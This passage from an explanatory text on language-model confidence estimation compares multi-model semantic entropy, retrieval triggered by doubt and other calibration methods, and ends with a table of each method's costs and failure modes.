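A second model may correctly answer questions that the first gets wrong. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, divided 40 samples equally among the models in a team and computed semantic entropy over all of them. If two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and one always answers Sydney while the other always answers Canberra, the combined samples show the disagreement, although each model alone would look certain.

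They tested teams drawn from 15 models on eleven tasks with multiple-choice or mathematical answers. Among 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member did with the same number of samples. The average gain was only 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over the median member. The comparison with the median may be fairer, since a developer often won't know in advance which model is best. The gains were less reliable for teams of weaker models. Teams also can't detect errors that all their members share, and Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude suggests that such errors are more common than chance would predict.

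A second model could also supply options for clustered self-assessment. If it added "Canberra" to the list, the first model could choose that over "Sydney", the answer it had given repeatedly. This would combine outside evidence with the model's own judgment and require only a few extra samples.

Retrieval goes further by giving the model a source to read. Searching for every question takes time, so developers often search only when the model seems unsure. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when a step looked unreliable, and a small classifier then decided whether to search. This triggered a search for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Of the answers that triggered a search, 83% were wrong. That is only somewhat higher than the roughly 70% that would result from searching every time, since the trained model got only about 29%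 of such questions right.

Searching only when the model expresses doubt will miss errors in its confident answers. Checking a random sample of confident answers would at least show how common those errors are. Retrieved pages can also be wrong or irrelevant, so finding a source doesn't by itself justify a score of 1.

### The methods compared

The table counts calls to the model beyond the one that produces the answer. "Text" means that a method works without token probabilities.

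| Method | Checked answers needed | Access needed | Extra calls per answer | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | No | Text | 0 or 1 | Stated percentage or phrase | Scores bunch at a few high values |
| P(True) | No | Token probabilities | 1 | Probability for one answer | Can accept answers that contradict each other |
| Self-consistency | No | Text | 1 per sample | Share of samples that agree | Gives repeated errors full confidence |
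| Semantic entropy | No | Text | 1 per sample | Uncertainty about the question | Shows no uncertainty about repeated errors |
| Clustered self-assessment | No | Token probabilities | 3 to 9 | Probability for one answer | Splits probability among several right answers; has no rival to show when samples agree |
| DINCO | No | Token probabilities; a weaker version needs only text | About 10 answers, plus a short judgment of each candidate | Score from 0 to 1 for one answer | Stays at 0.5 or above when samples agree |
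| Probe | Only if trained on correctness | Hidden states | 0 after training | Estimate of confidence or uncertainty | Can weaken on new kinds of question |
| Training for stated confidence | Yes, for training | Model weights | 0 after training | Stated percentage | Much weaker calibration outside the training subject |
| Training on semantic agreement | Yes, for training | Model weights; text afterwards | 1 per sample | Confidence based on semantic entropy | Learns little from errors that every attempt repeats |
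| Temperature scaling | Yes | Logits or option probabilities | 0 beyond the original score | Corrected probability | Stops fitting when questions or conditions change |
| Conformal prediction | Yes | Any score | 0 beyond the original score | Decision to answer or abstain, or a set of answers | Guarantee assumes similar questions and may not limit errors among accepted answers |
| Several models | No | Text from each model | 1 per sample | Agreement or entropy across models | Misses errors the models share |
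| Retrieval | No | Text and a search tool | At least 1, plus a search | New answer with a source | Misses confident errors if only doubt triggers it; sources can be wrong |
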